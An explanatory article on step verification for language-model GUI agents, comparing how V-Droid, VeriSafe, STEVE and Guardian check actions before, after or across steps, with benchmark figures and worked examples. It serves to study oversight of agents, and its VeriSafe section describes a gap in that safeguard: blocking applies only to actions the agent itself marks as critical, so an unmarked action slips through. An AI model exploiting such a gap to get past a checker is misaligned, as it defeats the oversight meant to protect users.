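# Step verification in GUI agents: what V-Droid, VeriSafe, STEVE and Guardian check, when they check it, and where a check after the action falls short

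## What it means to check a step, and the three moments at which it can be done

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by reading a screen and issuing taps, clicks, scrolls and typed text. GUI stands for graphical user interface, the windows, buttons and menus through which most people use a phone or computer. Programs operated these interfaces long before language models existed, but they followed scripts that someone had to revise when a layout changed. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) surveys the newer kind, in which a large language model reads a request in ordinary words and decides what to press. These agents are appealing because they can work across many applications. Most applications have a graphical interface, and many give outside programs no other way to use them.

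A GUI agent completes a task through small actions, often ten or twenty of them, and one wrong tap can spoil the rest of the task. Step verification adds an explicit judgement of each action, either to the agent or to the process that trains it. V-Droid, VeriSafe, STEVE and Guardian all do this. Their papers all describe it as verifying or checking, but the systems judge actions at different moments, and the timing determines what a judgement can still accomplish.

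### The loop of screen, action and new screen

Every GUI agent runs the same loop. It receives a view of the screen and picks one action, the device carries out the action, and a new screen appears. One pass through the loop is a step. The recorded sequence of screens and actions for a whole task is a trajectory.

A GUI agent receives the screen as a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. An accessibility tree is a structured list of the elements on the screen, with their types, labels and positions, which operating systems provide for aids such as screen readers. The tree gives exact names for things that a model might misread in a screenshot, while the screenshot shows icons and images that the tree may describe badly or leave out. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) supplies both to the agents it tests, and lets them tap, swipe, type and press the home and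 back buttons.

*Windows Agent Arena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) models the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t the computer is in a state sₜ. The agent receives an observation oₜ and produces an action aₜ, and a transition function T gives the next state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), along with a new observation oₜ₊₁. The loop ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or when it runs out of permitted steps. The process is partially observable because the state includes things the screen doesn't show, such as the contents of a closed file or a setting two menus away. A check that reads only screens misses these too.

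### Generators and verifiers

The generator is the component that proposes an action. A verifier is any model or set of rules that judges an action or a result but does not propose actions. In most GUI agents, the language model is the generator. It reads the screen and writes the next action. In *V-Droid* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a simple program instead lists the actions that the accessibility tree makes available, and the language model is the verifier, which only scores them.

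Their reason is that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, which they call the generation-verification gap. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), who designed VeriSafe, doubt that this gap helps much before an action is taken. They argue in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* that a model must then predict the action's effect, which can be as hard as choosing the action, or harder. Both views may be right, but for different actions. A model can tell from the label that a "Delete" button does not suit a request to rename a file. But whether a "Continue" button will charge a credit card depends on how the app works, and the screen may not show that.

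### Before the action, after it, and after the run

In an invented example, a user tells the agent to text Ana that dinner is at eight. The contact list has both an Ana and an Anna, and the agent is about to tap Anna.

A pre-action check takes the form V(screen, action), where V is the verifier. The user's instruction is always an input too, but the notation omits it for brevity. In this example, the verifier has the contact list and the proposed tap. The label is enough to judge the tap, and refusing it delays the agent by a few seconds. Still, the verifier has little evidence. If the row showed a photograph and no name, it would have to infer which conversation the tap would open.

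A check before the action can either predict the action's effect or derive it. V-Droid's model predicts implicitly. It receives no forecast of the next screen, so any prediction it makes must be contained in its score. VeriSafe derives the effect from code that the app's developer has added, which reports the expected change in the app before the tap takes effect. This removes most of the guesswork but requires the developer's help.

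A post-action check takes the form V(screen, action, next screen). By this point the tap has happened and a conversation is open with "Anna" at the top, so the verifier can compare the two screens instead of predicting the result. Zhang and colleagues list the evidence a device provides after an action: visible differences between the two screenshots, changes in the tree of elements, and sometimes a return value or an error message. If the tap was a mistake, the agent can go back to the contact list without having done any harm.

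That outcome depends on which action the check follows. If the agent types the text and taps Send before a verifier notices the wrong name, the check is correct but Anna already has the message. Lee and colleagues say that seeing the resulting screen makes a judgement more accurate, but that for a payment or a message, the judgement comes too late to prevent the mistake.

The result of a check after the action also depends on what the verifier is told to judge about the two screens. Many agents make this check with a reflection agent, a second language-model call that reviews the step and comments on it in words. According to *BacktrackAgent* (2025), the reflection agent in Mobile-Agent-v2, an earlier phone agent, compares the screens before and after each operation to decide whether the operation was effective, so that the agent does not repeat useless actions. If the verifier checks only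 whether a conversation opened, the tap on Anna counts as effective. To detect the error, it has to compare the tap with the instruction. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) therefore makes the instruction an explicit input, and its verifier returns a probability of success, a progress score and an error type. One of the error types is "wrong target", which would fit the tap on Anna.

Offline labelling uses the same evidence after the run has ended. *STEVE* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) defines its check as yₜ = V(xₜ, {rₜ, aₜ}, xₜ₊₁), where xₜ and xₜ₊₁ are the screens before and after the action, rₜ is the agent's written reasoning, aₜ is the action and yₜ is a verdict of right or wrong. Apart from the reasoning, this is the formula of a post-action check. But a post-action check returns the verdict to the agent while the task is still open, whereas offline labelling stores it as training data. That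 may make a later version of the agent less likely to confuse Ana with Anna, but it doesn't help the user whose text went to the wrong person.

Guardian, a framework for automated mobile app testing, does not fit neatly into any of these forms because it can check actions from before the latest step. It uses information that arrives during the run to find earlier actions that no longer make sense, and withdraws them. For example, a contact list might show two people called Ana, and only a profile page opened two steps later might reveal that the agent picked the wrong one. Comparing the screens before and after the original tap would not expose the mistake, because both would look correct. Guardian's check is still a post-action check because it happens after execution, but its evidence can span several steps.

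An agent can also check at more than one moment. *PrecogUI* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the results of candidate actions before choosing one, then checks the new screen and rolls back if the result is wrong. Qian's verifier normally works after the action, but it can rank candidates beforehand if another model supplies a predicted next screen. VeriSafe normally checks before the action, but when an outcome depends on something like a server's reply, the app reports the change only once the outcome is known.

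### What a verdict is for

A system can use a verdict to choose among several candidate actions, block an action the agent has proposed, undo an action already taken, or label a recorded action so that a model can learn from it.

The timing of a check limits how its verdict can be used but does not dictate a single use. Choosing and blocking need a verdict before the action runs. Undoing is possible only after the action has run, and only if the app allows it to be reversed, so even an accurate verdict may be useless. Labelling tolerates the most delay because the judge has no time limit. The table compares the four systems. In the row for VeriSafe, the specification is a set of logical conditions, derived from the user's instruction, that the app's state must meet.

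| System | Moment of the check | Evidence | Kind of verifier | Use of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Droid | Before the action | Task, accessibility tree, summary of earlier steps | Language model trained to score candidate actions | Choosing |
| VeriSafe | Before the action; after it where the outcome cannot be known in advance | Change in the app's state, compared with the specification | Logical rules, from a specification that a language model writes | Blocking, with feedback to the agent |
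| STEVE | After the run | Screens before and after, the agent's reasoning and action | General-purpose vision-language model (GPT-4o) | Labelling |
| Guardian | During the run, once new information has arrived | What the run has revealed since the earlier actions | Control layer outside the language model | Undoing |

V-Droid and VeriSafe check steps mainly before the action. STEVE checks them afterwards, but only for training. Guardian revises earlier steps while the run is still going. The description of Guardian's verifier follows *ARIA* (2026), a paper on testing in-car infotainment systems. According to that paper, Guardian moves the tracking of the app's state and the logical constraints on the agent's actions out of the language model and into surrounding software.

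The moment at which a system checks a step limits what its results can show. A high success rate for V-Droid is evidence about scoring actions in advance, but not about whether checking the screen afterwards helps. If an agent improves after training on STEVE's labels, the labels were good enough to learn from, but this doesn't show what would happen if the same judge interrupted a live run. A single wrong verdict matters less in training, where it is one label among thousands, than in a live run, where it can send the agent off course.

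### A right step and a finished task

A step check tests whether one action was right, while an outcome check tests whether the whole task was achieved. The literature uses "verifier" for both. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines a verifier as a function of the user's goal and the entire trajectory, though it gives separate scores for how well the agent worked and whether the goal was met.

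An agent can take a wrong step and still complete the task. For example, an agent asked to text Ana might open Anna's conversation, back out, open Ana's and send the text. A run can also consist of sensible steps but stop before reaching the goal.

*VeriCUA* (2026) divides outcome checks into programs that inspect the state of an application and models that judge the recorded screens. Many of the published results on step verification come from two benchmarks that use programs, AndroidWorld and WindowsAgentArena. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, and it tests for success mainly by reading files, databases and settings on the device, with some checks of what the screen displays. WindowsAgentArena has 154 tasks on Windows. When the agent stops, a script examines the final state, for instance by comparing the agent's document with a correct copy.

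A success rate on either benchmark therefore measures end states. Bonatti and colleagues give no reward before the final step. AndroidWorld checks a texting task with a function called message_exists, which takes a phone number, the message text and the phone's message database. Such a test fails the agent that texted only Anna. It would presumably pass an agent that texted Anna first and then Ana, because Ana's message would exist, and the score would not reflect the mistaken text to Anna.

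Results from 2024 and 2025 remain useful for comparing an agent with and without a check under the same conditions, but they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. When the benchmarks appeared in 2024, the best agent that Rawles and colleagues tested completed 30.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks, compared with 80% for people. The best agent on WindowsAgentArena completed 19.5%, compared with 74.5% for people. Qian notes that Minitap has since reached 100% on AndroidWorld.

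### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A verifier misses an error when it accepts a wrong action or a failed step, and raises a false alarm when it flags a correct action or a successful step. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous in this field because "positive" can mean finding a fault or finding success. Lee and colleagues count a missed error as a false negative. *MAPLE* (2026) uses the same term for the opposite mistake, in which AndroidWorld's programmed test rejects an agent that completed the task by a valid but unexpected route.

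The harm each mistake does depends on how the verdict is used. When a verifier blocks actions, a missed error lets the text go to Anna, while a false alarm can halt a run that was going well. When it undoes actions, a false alarm throws away good work. When it labels training data, either mistake adds a wrongly labelled example.

Choosing works a little differently because V-Droid executes the highest-scoring candidate and has no pass mark. A low score for the right action does no harm if every other action scores lower. But if the verifier rates the correct tap on Ana at 0.90 and the tap on Anna at 0.91, the agent opens the wrong conversation despite the high score for the correct tap.

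## V-Droid scores every possible action before it acts

Dai and colleagues released V-Droid in March 2025. Its language model scores listed actions instead of writing its own. They built it on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, which is small compared with the commercial models that many phone agents then used.

### From the screen to an action

At each step, V-Droid uses rules to turn every usable element in the accessibility tree into one or more candidate actions. A button becomes a tap, a text field becomes an instruction to type, and a long list becomes a scroll. V-Droid then adds default actions that aren't tied to an element, such as "navigate back". For the contact list in the earlier example, the candidates would include tapping Ana, tapping Anna, scrolling down the list and returning to the previous screen. A single step can have about 50 candidates.

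V-Droid writes a separate prompt for each possible action. The prompt contains the user's task, the screen, a memory of the earlier steps and the action, and ends with the question of whether the action helps with the task. Language models reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and V-Droid derives its score from the first token alone. In effect, the score measures how strongly the model favors answering yes.

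V-Droid chooses the highest-scoring action, but that action may still be incomplete. The list can include "type into the message field" but not every message a person might want to send, so a language model writes the text after that action is chosen. The scores therefore cover the decision to type but not the words. If the model wrote the wrong time for dinner, that step's scores would not reveal the mistake. V-Droid's next chance to catch it would come one step later, when the text is on the screen and tapping Send is one of the candidate actions.

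The phone then carries out the action and shows a new screen. A language model updates the working memory, a running summary of what has happened, and the next step begins.

### Fifty checks in less than a second

Dai and colleagues make V-Droid's fifty model calls per step practical by using only the first token of each response. A language model can process all the tokens in a prompt in parallel, a stage called prefilling, but it generates its response one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model. An agent that explains its reasoning in 200 tokens therefore needs about 200 passes in sequence, while V-Droid's work is nearly all prefilling.

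Batching saves more time, because a graphics processor can handle many prompts at once. Prefix caching also helps. The prompts for one step are identical up to the candidate action, so the model can store its intermediate results for the shared part and reuse them. If the shared part were 3,000 tokens long and each of fifty candidates added 30, processing every prompt in full would take 151,500 tokens. Processing the shared part only once would reduce the total to 4,500.

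*Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, puts V-Droid's input at 2,600 to 8,900 tokens and its time per decision at 0.7 seconds, or 14 milliseconds per candidate when there are 50. A whole step takes 4.3 seconds. Updating the memory takes 3.03 of those seconds, more than four times as long as choosing the action. The memory is a written summary, so a model has to generate it token by token and can't use the one-token shortcut.

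The survey contrasts V-Droid's 4.3 seconds per step with more than 20 seconds for typical mobile agents, but some older agents were already quick. *MobileAgentBench* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) timed five older agents, including AppAgent at 26.1 seconds per action and AutoDroid at 4.9. V-Droid ran on different hardware, so small timing gaps mean little. AutoDroid completed only 27% of the benchmark's tasks, while V-Droid later completed 49% at a similar speed.

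### Training on pairs of actions

The scores are useful only if the right action tends to come out on top. Dai and colleagues train the model on pairs of actions for the same screen, one right and one wrong. A step with 50 candidates, of which one is right, contains 49 possible pairs. For each pair, the training loss is

L = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of the right action, s⁻ is the score of the wrong one, and the logarithm is natural. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss by raising the right action's score relative to the wrong one's.

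| Score of right action | Score of wrong action | Difference | σ(difference) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 |

The loss also determines how strongly each pair corrects the model. The magnitude of its slope with respect to the score difference is 1 − σ(s⁺ − s⁻), which is 0.18 when the right action leads by 1.5 and 0.82 when it trails by 1.5. The wrongly ordered pair therefore produces about four and a half times as much correction as the correctly ordered one. The near tie from the earlier example, with Ana at 0.90 and Anna at 0.91, has a loss of about 0.70, almost the same as if the two scores were equal.

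The training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both would leave it unchanged. This suits a system that picks the best action from a list, but training gives a score no fixed meaning on its own. V-Droid therefore has no minimum score that an action must reach, even when every candidate is bad.

*Android Coach* (Gan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also trains a judge of single steps, but labels each action separately. An action counts as right if it matches the one taken at that point in a successful run, and as wrong otherwise. Like V-Droid, the system evaluates several actions for one screen without executing them all, but it does this during training, where estimating each action's value replaces slow trials on an emulated phone. The trained agent generates actions in the usual way.

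### Reverse actions

V-Droid's training data includes self-correction pairs, which put the model on a screen that a wrong action has led to. The right answer is a reverse action that undoes the mistake, such as "navigate back". These pairs are needed because pairs taken only from successful runs would show the model only screens on the way to the goal, and a live agent also lands on screens it should not have reached.

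V-Droid completes 59.5% of AndroidWorld's tasks with these pairs in its training data and 52.2% without them. The pairs make up only 2.5% of the data because when Dai and colleagues added more, the agent kept pressing "back".

The balance is probably so delicate because "Navigate back" is a candidate on almost every screen but is nearly always wrong when a run is going well. Ordinary pairs therefore lower its score, while self-correction pairs raise it. The model has to learn to use the task, the screen and the memory to tell when going back is right. If it trains on too many self-correction pairs, it can learn to rate "back" highly everywhere. In a live run this amounts to a false alarm, because the agent abandons a correct step.

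V-Droid scores "navigate back" like any other candidate action. It has no separate component that detects a failed step and reverses it, so it goes back only when "navigate back" gets the highest score on the list. Each wrong tap it repairs this way adds at least two steps, the tap itself and the return.

### Where human annotators step in

Labelling every step by hand would be slow, and most steps are easy. Dai and colleagues let the partly trained verifier run tasks and use the spread of its scores to decide when a person should take over. Their measure is entropy. If the scores are converted into shares pᵢ that add up to one, the entropy is

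H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is low when one action has nearly all of the share and high when several actions have similar shares. For three candidates with shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, H is about 0.11. If the actions for Ana and Anna each have 0.49 and a third action has 0.02, H is about 0.78. The annotator can leave the first of these steps to the agent and choose the action in the second. The corrected steps become training data for the next version of the verifier, which should then produce a high H less often.

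However, entropy measures only the verifier's uncertainty, and a verifier can be confident and wrong. A verifier that gave Anna a share of 0.98 would produce the same low entropy as one that gave Ana that share, so entropy alone would not bring in a person. The method saves labour on steps where the verifier is uncertain, but it needs another signal, such as a task that visibly fails, to expose confident errors.

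### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar apps

Dai and colleagues tested V-Droid on three benchmarks, and the differences between them matter for reading the scores.

| Benchmark | Tasks | How it judges success | Apps in V-Droid's training data? | V-Droid's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 116 in 20 apps | Mainly the final state of the device | Yes | 59.5% |
| AndroidLab | 138 in 9 apps | Required elements on successive screens; a language model grades answers to questions | No | 38.3% |
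| MobileAgentBench | 100 in 10 apps | Final screen, plus taps on buttons such as Save | No | 49% |

V-Droid learned from apps and tasks in AndroidWorld itself. Rawles and colleagues generate each task from a template with changing details, so the agent could not simply replay a recorded answer, but it could still learn where the buttons are and how each app is organised. The scores on AndroidLab and MobileAgentBench are better evidence of how V-Droid handles unfamiliar apps.

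*AndroidLab* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts every run with the same clock, location and app contents, and its apps work offline. In 93 of the 138 tasks the agent has to carry out an action, and in the other 45 it has to find something out. An action task usually consists of sub-goals, each tied to particular elements in the interface tree, and the agent must reach all of them. When the benchmark appeared, the best model completed 31.2% of the tasks.

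The apps in MobileAgentBench are simpler. They come from one open-source collection without advertisements, and many tasks take fewer than six steps. The best earlier result was 40%, from AppAgent, which had explored the apps beforehand and written notes on them. Wang and colleagues also stop a run after twice the minimum number of steps, which leaves little room for reverse actions. A wrong tap and a return use up both permitted steps on a task that needs one tap, but on a task that needs three, the agent can still finish in five of its six steps.

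V-Droid's success rate is 21 points lower on AndroidLab than on AndroidWorld. This could be because AndroidLab's apps are unfamiliar to V-Droid or because the benchmark is harder. Gan and colleagues list similar scores on both benchmarks for some general-purpose models: 41.0% on AndroidWorld and 40.6% on AndroidLab for Claude Sonnet 4, and 34.5% and 31.2% for GPT-4o. This suggests that the unfamiliar apps explain V-Droid's drop. But the agent in *MobileUse* (2025), built on the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, fell almost as far, from 62.9% to 44.2%. Unfamiliar apps probably account for part of V-Droid's drop, but these figures aren't enough to determine how much.

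Other agents soon overtook V-Droid's 2025 results. *MobileUse* appeared four months later and relies on reflection after the action. Its 3.4-point lead on AndroidWorld is weak evidence about when to check, since its model has nine times as many parameters as V-Droid's and can see screenshots. In September 2025, *MobileRL* (2025) reported 80.2% on AndroidWorld and 53.6% on AndroidLab for a nine-billion-parameter model trained by trial and error on tasks from both benchmarks. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, counted five agents at 100% on AndroidWorld's public leaderboard on 9 November 2026. V-Droid remains of interest for its controlled experiments, which compare versions of the same system.

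### How much of the gain comes from scoring

In one experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a model for three roles on equal data. The generator wrote the next action and completed 27.4% of AndroidWorld's tasks. The selector chose an action from a list of candidates and completed 35.8%. The verifier scored the candidates one by one and completed 47.4%.

The selector scored 8.4 points higher than the generator, which suggests that a ready-made list of actions is useful in itself, perhaps because it rules out actions that aren't available on the screen. The verifier scored a further 11.6 points higher, and the list can't explain that gain because the selector had one too. The gain comes from judging each action separately, or from the training this allows, in which a single labelled step yields many comparisons. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. All three scores are well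 below the finished system's 59.5%, so they compare the roles without measuring the best that each could reach.

Scoring gains little or nothing without training. The original Llama model completed 0% of the tasks when used as a verifier. The way errors multiply over a long task could help explain this result. An agent that chose correctly 80% of the time and could never repair a mistake would finish a ten-step task in 11% of attempts, and an untrained scorer facing 50 candidates may choose correctly far less than 80% of the time.

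GPT-4, a much stronger model, completed 34.5% of tasks as a verifier and 29.6% as a generator, again without special training. The verifier did better, as expected, but only by about six tasks out of 116, and results on this benchmark vary by more than that from run to run. When Favreau and colleagues ran an early version of their own agent twice on all 116 tasks, 17 tasks succeeded in one run and failed in the other. Some of those changes cancel out in the total, but a six-task lead is still weak evidence. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 20-point gap between the trained verifier and the trained generator.

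*Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) found the same dependence on training in agents that carry out household tasks in simulated homes. In these agents, a model proposes several actions and a verifier picks one. A fine-tuned verifier consistently beat both an untrained verifier and the model acting alone. The study also addresses a limitation of Dai and colleagues' three-way comparison for V-Droid, which used the same data for each method but not the same amount of computation, because a verifier calls the model many times per step and a generator only once. It gave a majority vote among proposed actions the same total number of model calls as the verifier, and concluded that fine-tuning is crucial for the extra computation to improve results.

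### The memory looks at what happened

V-Droid does all its scoring before it acts, so the scores can't show whether the action worked. It gets that information from the next screen and its working memory, and the memory matters about as much as the scoring. V-Droid completes 59.5% of AndroidWorld's tasks when a language model writes the memory summaries, 46.1% when fixed rules produce them, and 40.0% when the memory is just a list of past actions.

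The list of actions shows the verifier that the agent tapped Save, but not whether the app saved the file or displayed an error because the name was already taken. The current screen may show which happened, but it doesn't show what was on an earlier screen. If a task involves reading a price in one app and entering it in another, the price has to be recorded in between. A written summary can record it, and can also note that an action had no effect.

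V-Droid loses 19.5 points without summaries, nearly as many as the 20 points by which the trained verifier beats the trained generator. The two experiments have different starting points, so these figures don't show how much of the success rate each part contributes. But the success rate depends on more than pre-action checking, because V-Droid also looks at the result of every step and performs much worse without a good account of that result.

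Still, the summary is not a full post-action check, because it describes the screen without judging whether the action was correct. If V-Droid tapped Anna instead of Ana, a good summary would record that Anna's conversation is open. V-Droid would evaluate the mistake only at the next step, when it scores "navigate back" against typing the message. Its response therefore depends on the summary describing the screen correctly and the scores then reflecting the mismatch between that description and the task. If the summary wrongly identifies the open conversation as Ana's, the scorer may well rate typing the message highest.

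### Where V-Droid fails

Dai and colleagues traced V-Droid's failures to four causes: wrong decisions, bad memory, missing actions and the lack of vision. In a wrong decision, the correct action was on the list but another scored higher. More or better training pairs might fix this. The other causes lie outside the scoring. Bad memory, as with the misreported conversation, can make even a good scorer choose poorly.

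A verifier can't pick an action that nobody proposed. *Think Twice, Act Once* measured how often a set of proposed actions contained at least one correct action, and found that it usually did. V-Droid takes its candidates from the accessibility tree instead of a model's suggestions, so its coverage depends on how well the app describes its controls there. An app that draws its own controls may leave them out of the tree. The tree can also be unavailable. Wang and colleagues report that UIAutomator, a standard Android tool for reading the tree, fails on screens with persistent animations or video. Xu and colleagues replaced a similar tool because it failed on pages such as audio players, which have moving progress bars. When the right action is missing, the scores don't show it, because the training includes no score level that means "none of these".

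The same design means V-Droid works only from text, so it can't tell two unlabelled icons apart or find the photograph with a dog in it. This may lower its scores on existing benchmarks less than one would expect. AutoDroid, which also works from text, beat some of the agents with vision in Wang and colleagues' test. When Favreau and colleagues removed their agent's combined use of screenshots and the interface tree, its success rate on 90 AndroidWorld tasks fell by 3.3 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. But most apps in these benchmarks label their controls well enough for a program to find them. Wang and colleagues expect screenshots to help when a task involves recognising an image or when the tree is unavailable.

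## VeriSafe tests actions against a logical specification

V-Droid scores an action with a trained model, and nobody can trace the score back to a reason. Lee and colleagues built VeriSafe so that each verdict follows from written conditions. When a task starts, a language model translates the user's instruction into these conditions, which form the specification. Ordinary program code then checks the agent's actions against them. VeriSafe sits between an existing GUI agent and the app, where it can hold back a tap before it takes effect.

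### Three rules for one reservation

Lee and colleagues explain the method with an instruction to reserve restaurant R before 7 PM, and to do nothing if the restaurant isn't available at that time. The specification has three rules:

- R₁: RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available = true) → Reserve
- R₂: Reserve ∧ ReserveResult(success = true) → Done
- R₃: RestaurantInfo(name = "R") ∧ ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available ≠ true) → Done

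The symbol ∧ means "and", and everything to the left of an arrow must hold before the agent may reach what is on its right. The smallest unit is a constraint, which compares one variable with a fixed value, as in time < 19:00. A predicate is a statement that is either true or false. ReserveInfo is a state predicate. It groups the constraints on one part of the app's state and is true only when all of them hold. Reserve is an objective, or intermediate goal. R₂ uses it as a predicate, so the agent has to satisfy R₁ before it can finish through R₂.

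Each rule is a Horn clause, p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ → o, in which any number of predicates joined by "and" lead to a single conclusion o. A Horn clause has no "or" among its conditions, so alternatives need separate rules. Two rules therefore end in Done, one for a successful reservation and one for a restaurant with no table. In the conference slides *VeriSafe Agent*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) call more expressive logics inefficient for writing specifications.

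Every variable starts out undefined, and any constraint on an undefined variable is false. This rule matters most for R₃, where "available ≠ true" would otherwise hold before the agent had looked at any time slot. VeriSafe could then count the task as finished as soon as the agent had found the restaurant and picked an early enough time.

Suppose the agent searches for R, which sets the name to "R" and makes RestaurantInfo true. It then picks 18:00 today, the app shows a free table, and ReserveInfo becomes true. When the agent proposes to tap Reserve, every predicate in R₁ holds, so VeriSafe allows the tap. The app then shows that the reservation succeeded, which satisfies R₂ and completes the task.

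Suppose the agent picks 19:30 instead. The constraint time < 19:00 is false, so VeriSafe warns the agent. If the agent keeps the late slot and proposes to tap Reserve, R₁ doesn't hold and VeriSafe blocks the tap. The restaurant hasn't received a reservation, and the agent can go back to the list of times.

### What the app has to report

The rules need exact values for the restaurant's name, the time and the availability. VeriSafe gets them from the app through a code library that the app's developer builds in.

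The developer first declares the app's states. Each declaration has a name, a description in words and a list of typed variables. A variable can be text, a number, true or false, a date, a time or an item from a fixed list. RestaurantInfo, for instance, has one text variable, the restaurant's name. The language model can use only the declared states when it writes a specification. If a user asks for a table by the window and the developer never declared a variable for seating, the specification cannot include the request.

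The developer then adds triggers, pieces of code that update the variables when something happens in the app. Most triggers belong to a click handler, the code that an app runs when someone taps a button. VeriSafe's library wraps this handler in a second one, which runs first when the agent taps and reports the state change the tap would cause. VeriSafe checks this change against the rules, and the original handler runs only if the action passes.

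The report is only the developer's statement of what a button will do, and it can be wrong or incomplete. In Lee and colleagues' sample code, tapping the search button sets the restaurant's name to the text in the search box. If the agent searches for R and then opens restaurant S from the results, the name stays "R" unless the developer has put another trigger on the results list, and a booking at S could then pass R₁.

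Developers therefore have to decide how fine-grained the reported states should be. In an address form, for example, the street, city and postcode mean little until the agent submits them together, so a check after each field would raise false alarms about an unfinished address. With too few triggers, however, the checks miss errors, as in the restaurant search. Because a missed error can do more damage than a false alarm, Lee and colleagues advise developers to start with fine-grained states and relax them later. They estimate that each state takes 5 to 10 lines of code.

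When a result depends on a server's reply, the developer updates the state directly after the reply arrives, without a wrapped handler. ReserveResult in R₂ is updated this way, so one specification contains both a pre-action check in R₁ and a post-action check in R₂. The post-action check can establish whether the agent has finished, but it runs after the reservation has been made.

### Writing the specification and testing it

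GPT-4o writes the specification from the instruction and the declared states, and the draft then goes through two tests. The first is a program that checks the grammar of the rules and the types of the values. A constraint such as name ≥ 100 fails because the name is text, and the program returns an error message that the model can use to correct its draft. This test is reliable but checks only form, so if the model wrote time > 19:00 by mistake, the rule would still pass.

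The second test checks whether the specification matches the meaning of the user's instruction. One language model translates the specification back into ordinary words, and another compares the translation with the instruction. If the draft had left out the 7 PM limit, the translation would leave it out too, and the second model could send the draft back with an explanation. The test can fail because both models can make mistakes.

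When an app declares a great many states, the model sometimes picks unsuitable ones. VeriSafe therefore keeps specifications that have worked and offers their predicates as candidates when a similar instruction arrives. The evaluation covers VeriSafe with and without this memory. The tests with memory assume that VeriSafe already has a list of candidate predicates for the exact instruction under test. Their results therefore show how it handles familiar requests, and the tests without memory are a better guide to its performance on new ones.

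A user may write "January 1st" where the app stores "Jan 01", so VeriSafe compares text values by turning them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It treats two values as equal if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.7. This measure is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The method is sensible for dates but risky for names. If VeriSafe compared recipients this way in the texting example, it might well treat Ana and Anna as the same person. So whether a constraint holds can depend on a trained model, even though the rules are strict logic.

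### Warnings, blocks and a list of what remains

VeriSafe checks at two levels because a false predicate doesn't always mean a mistake. An agent that is buying three apples may have to press "+" three times, and the condition "quantity = 3" is false after the first two presses. VeriSafe therefore only gives advice at each change of state. If a predicate is false, VeriSafe withdraws the update and sends the agent what Lee and colleagues call soft feedback, a description of the state the instruction requires. In the slides' example of a flight booking, the agent selects 11 November for the return, and the feedback gives the correct date, 9 November. If the agent proposes the same action again, VeriSafe allows it.

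The check becomes binding at critical actions, those meant to achieve an objective such as Reserve. VeriSafe requires every predicate in the corresponding rule to hold. If any doesn't, it blocks the action, no matter how often the agent retries, and sends hard feedback, which lists all the unmet conditions.

A third kind, roadmap feedback, is given whether or not the agent has made a mistake. It puts the rules into words and marks the conditions that the agent has already met. Once the agent has found R, the roadmap marks the restaurant condition as met and lists the date, time and availability as conditions still to be met before the agent reserves.

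VeriSafe can block an action only if the acting agent has marked it as critical. This is a serious weakness, because the block depends on the judgement of the agent it is supposed to restrain. Lee and colleagues changed the agent's prompt so that it adds the mark whenever an action is meant to achieve an objective. If the agent taps Reserve with 19:30 selected and omits the mark, VeriSafe can at most warn it, and a repeated tap goes through. Lee and colleagues do not report how often the agent marked its actions correctly.

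That judgement can be hard. Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *MobileGrail* that tapping Send may send something at once or only open a confirmation, and a small model often doesn't know which. They train a small safety model for phones and accept either verdict from it at such steps. An app's developer knows what each button does, so in VeriSafe the developer could put the mark on the Reserve button's trigger, and the agent would not have to decide.

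### Verdicts on 300 instructions

To measure accuracy, Lee and colleagues collected 150 instructions, each with a recorded run that carries it out correctly. They took 125 from LlamaTouch, an existing test set for phone agents that covers 18 apps. These tasks average 5.67 steps. They wrote the other 25, which average 19.16 steps and have at most 40. In one of these, the agent must find Florence cathedral in Google Maps, pick a nearby attraction with at least four stars and 2,000 reviews, and show a wheelchair-accessible walking route to it.

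VeriSafe then made 150 wrong cases by keeping the recordings and changing the instructions. For example, it paired a recording of a search for top-selling books in Play Books with an instruction to look for newly released ones. A verifier should accept the original pair and flag the altered one.

VeriSafe classified 94.3% of the 300 cases correctly without memory and 98.33% with it. With memory, it made five errors. It missed one of the 150 wrong cases (0.7%) and raised false alarms on four of the 150 correct ones (2.7%).

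The VeriSafe paper compares its method with two reflection agents, also run with GPT-4o. One reviews a proposed action before the app carries it out, and the other reviews it once the resulting screen appears. The later slides give F1 scores for all the methods. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged cases that are wrong and recall R is the share of wrong cases that the verifier flags.

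| Verifier | F1 on short tasks | F1 on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection before the action | 73.7% | 46.2% |
| Reflection after the action | 84.7% | 59.6% |
| VeriSafe without memory | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| VeriSafe with memory | 99.0% | 94.1% |

With the same underlying model, seeing the resulting screen raised F1 by 11 points on short tasks and 13 on long ones, which directly supports the view that a check after the action is more accurate. But neither reflection agent was much use on the long tasks. Both had a lower F1 than a verifier that flagged everything, which would score 67% (50% precision and 100% recall) on a test set where half the cases are wrong.

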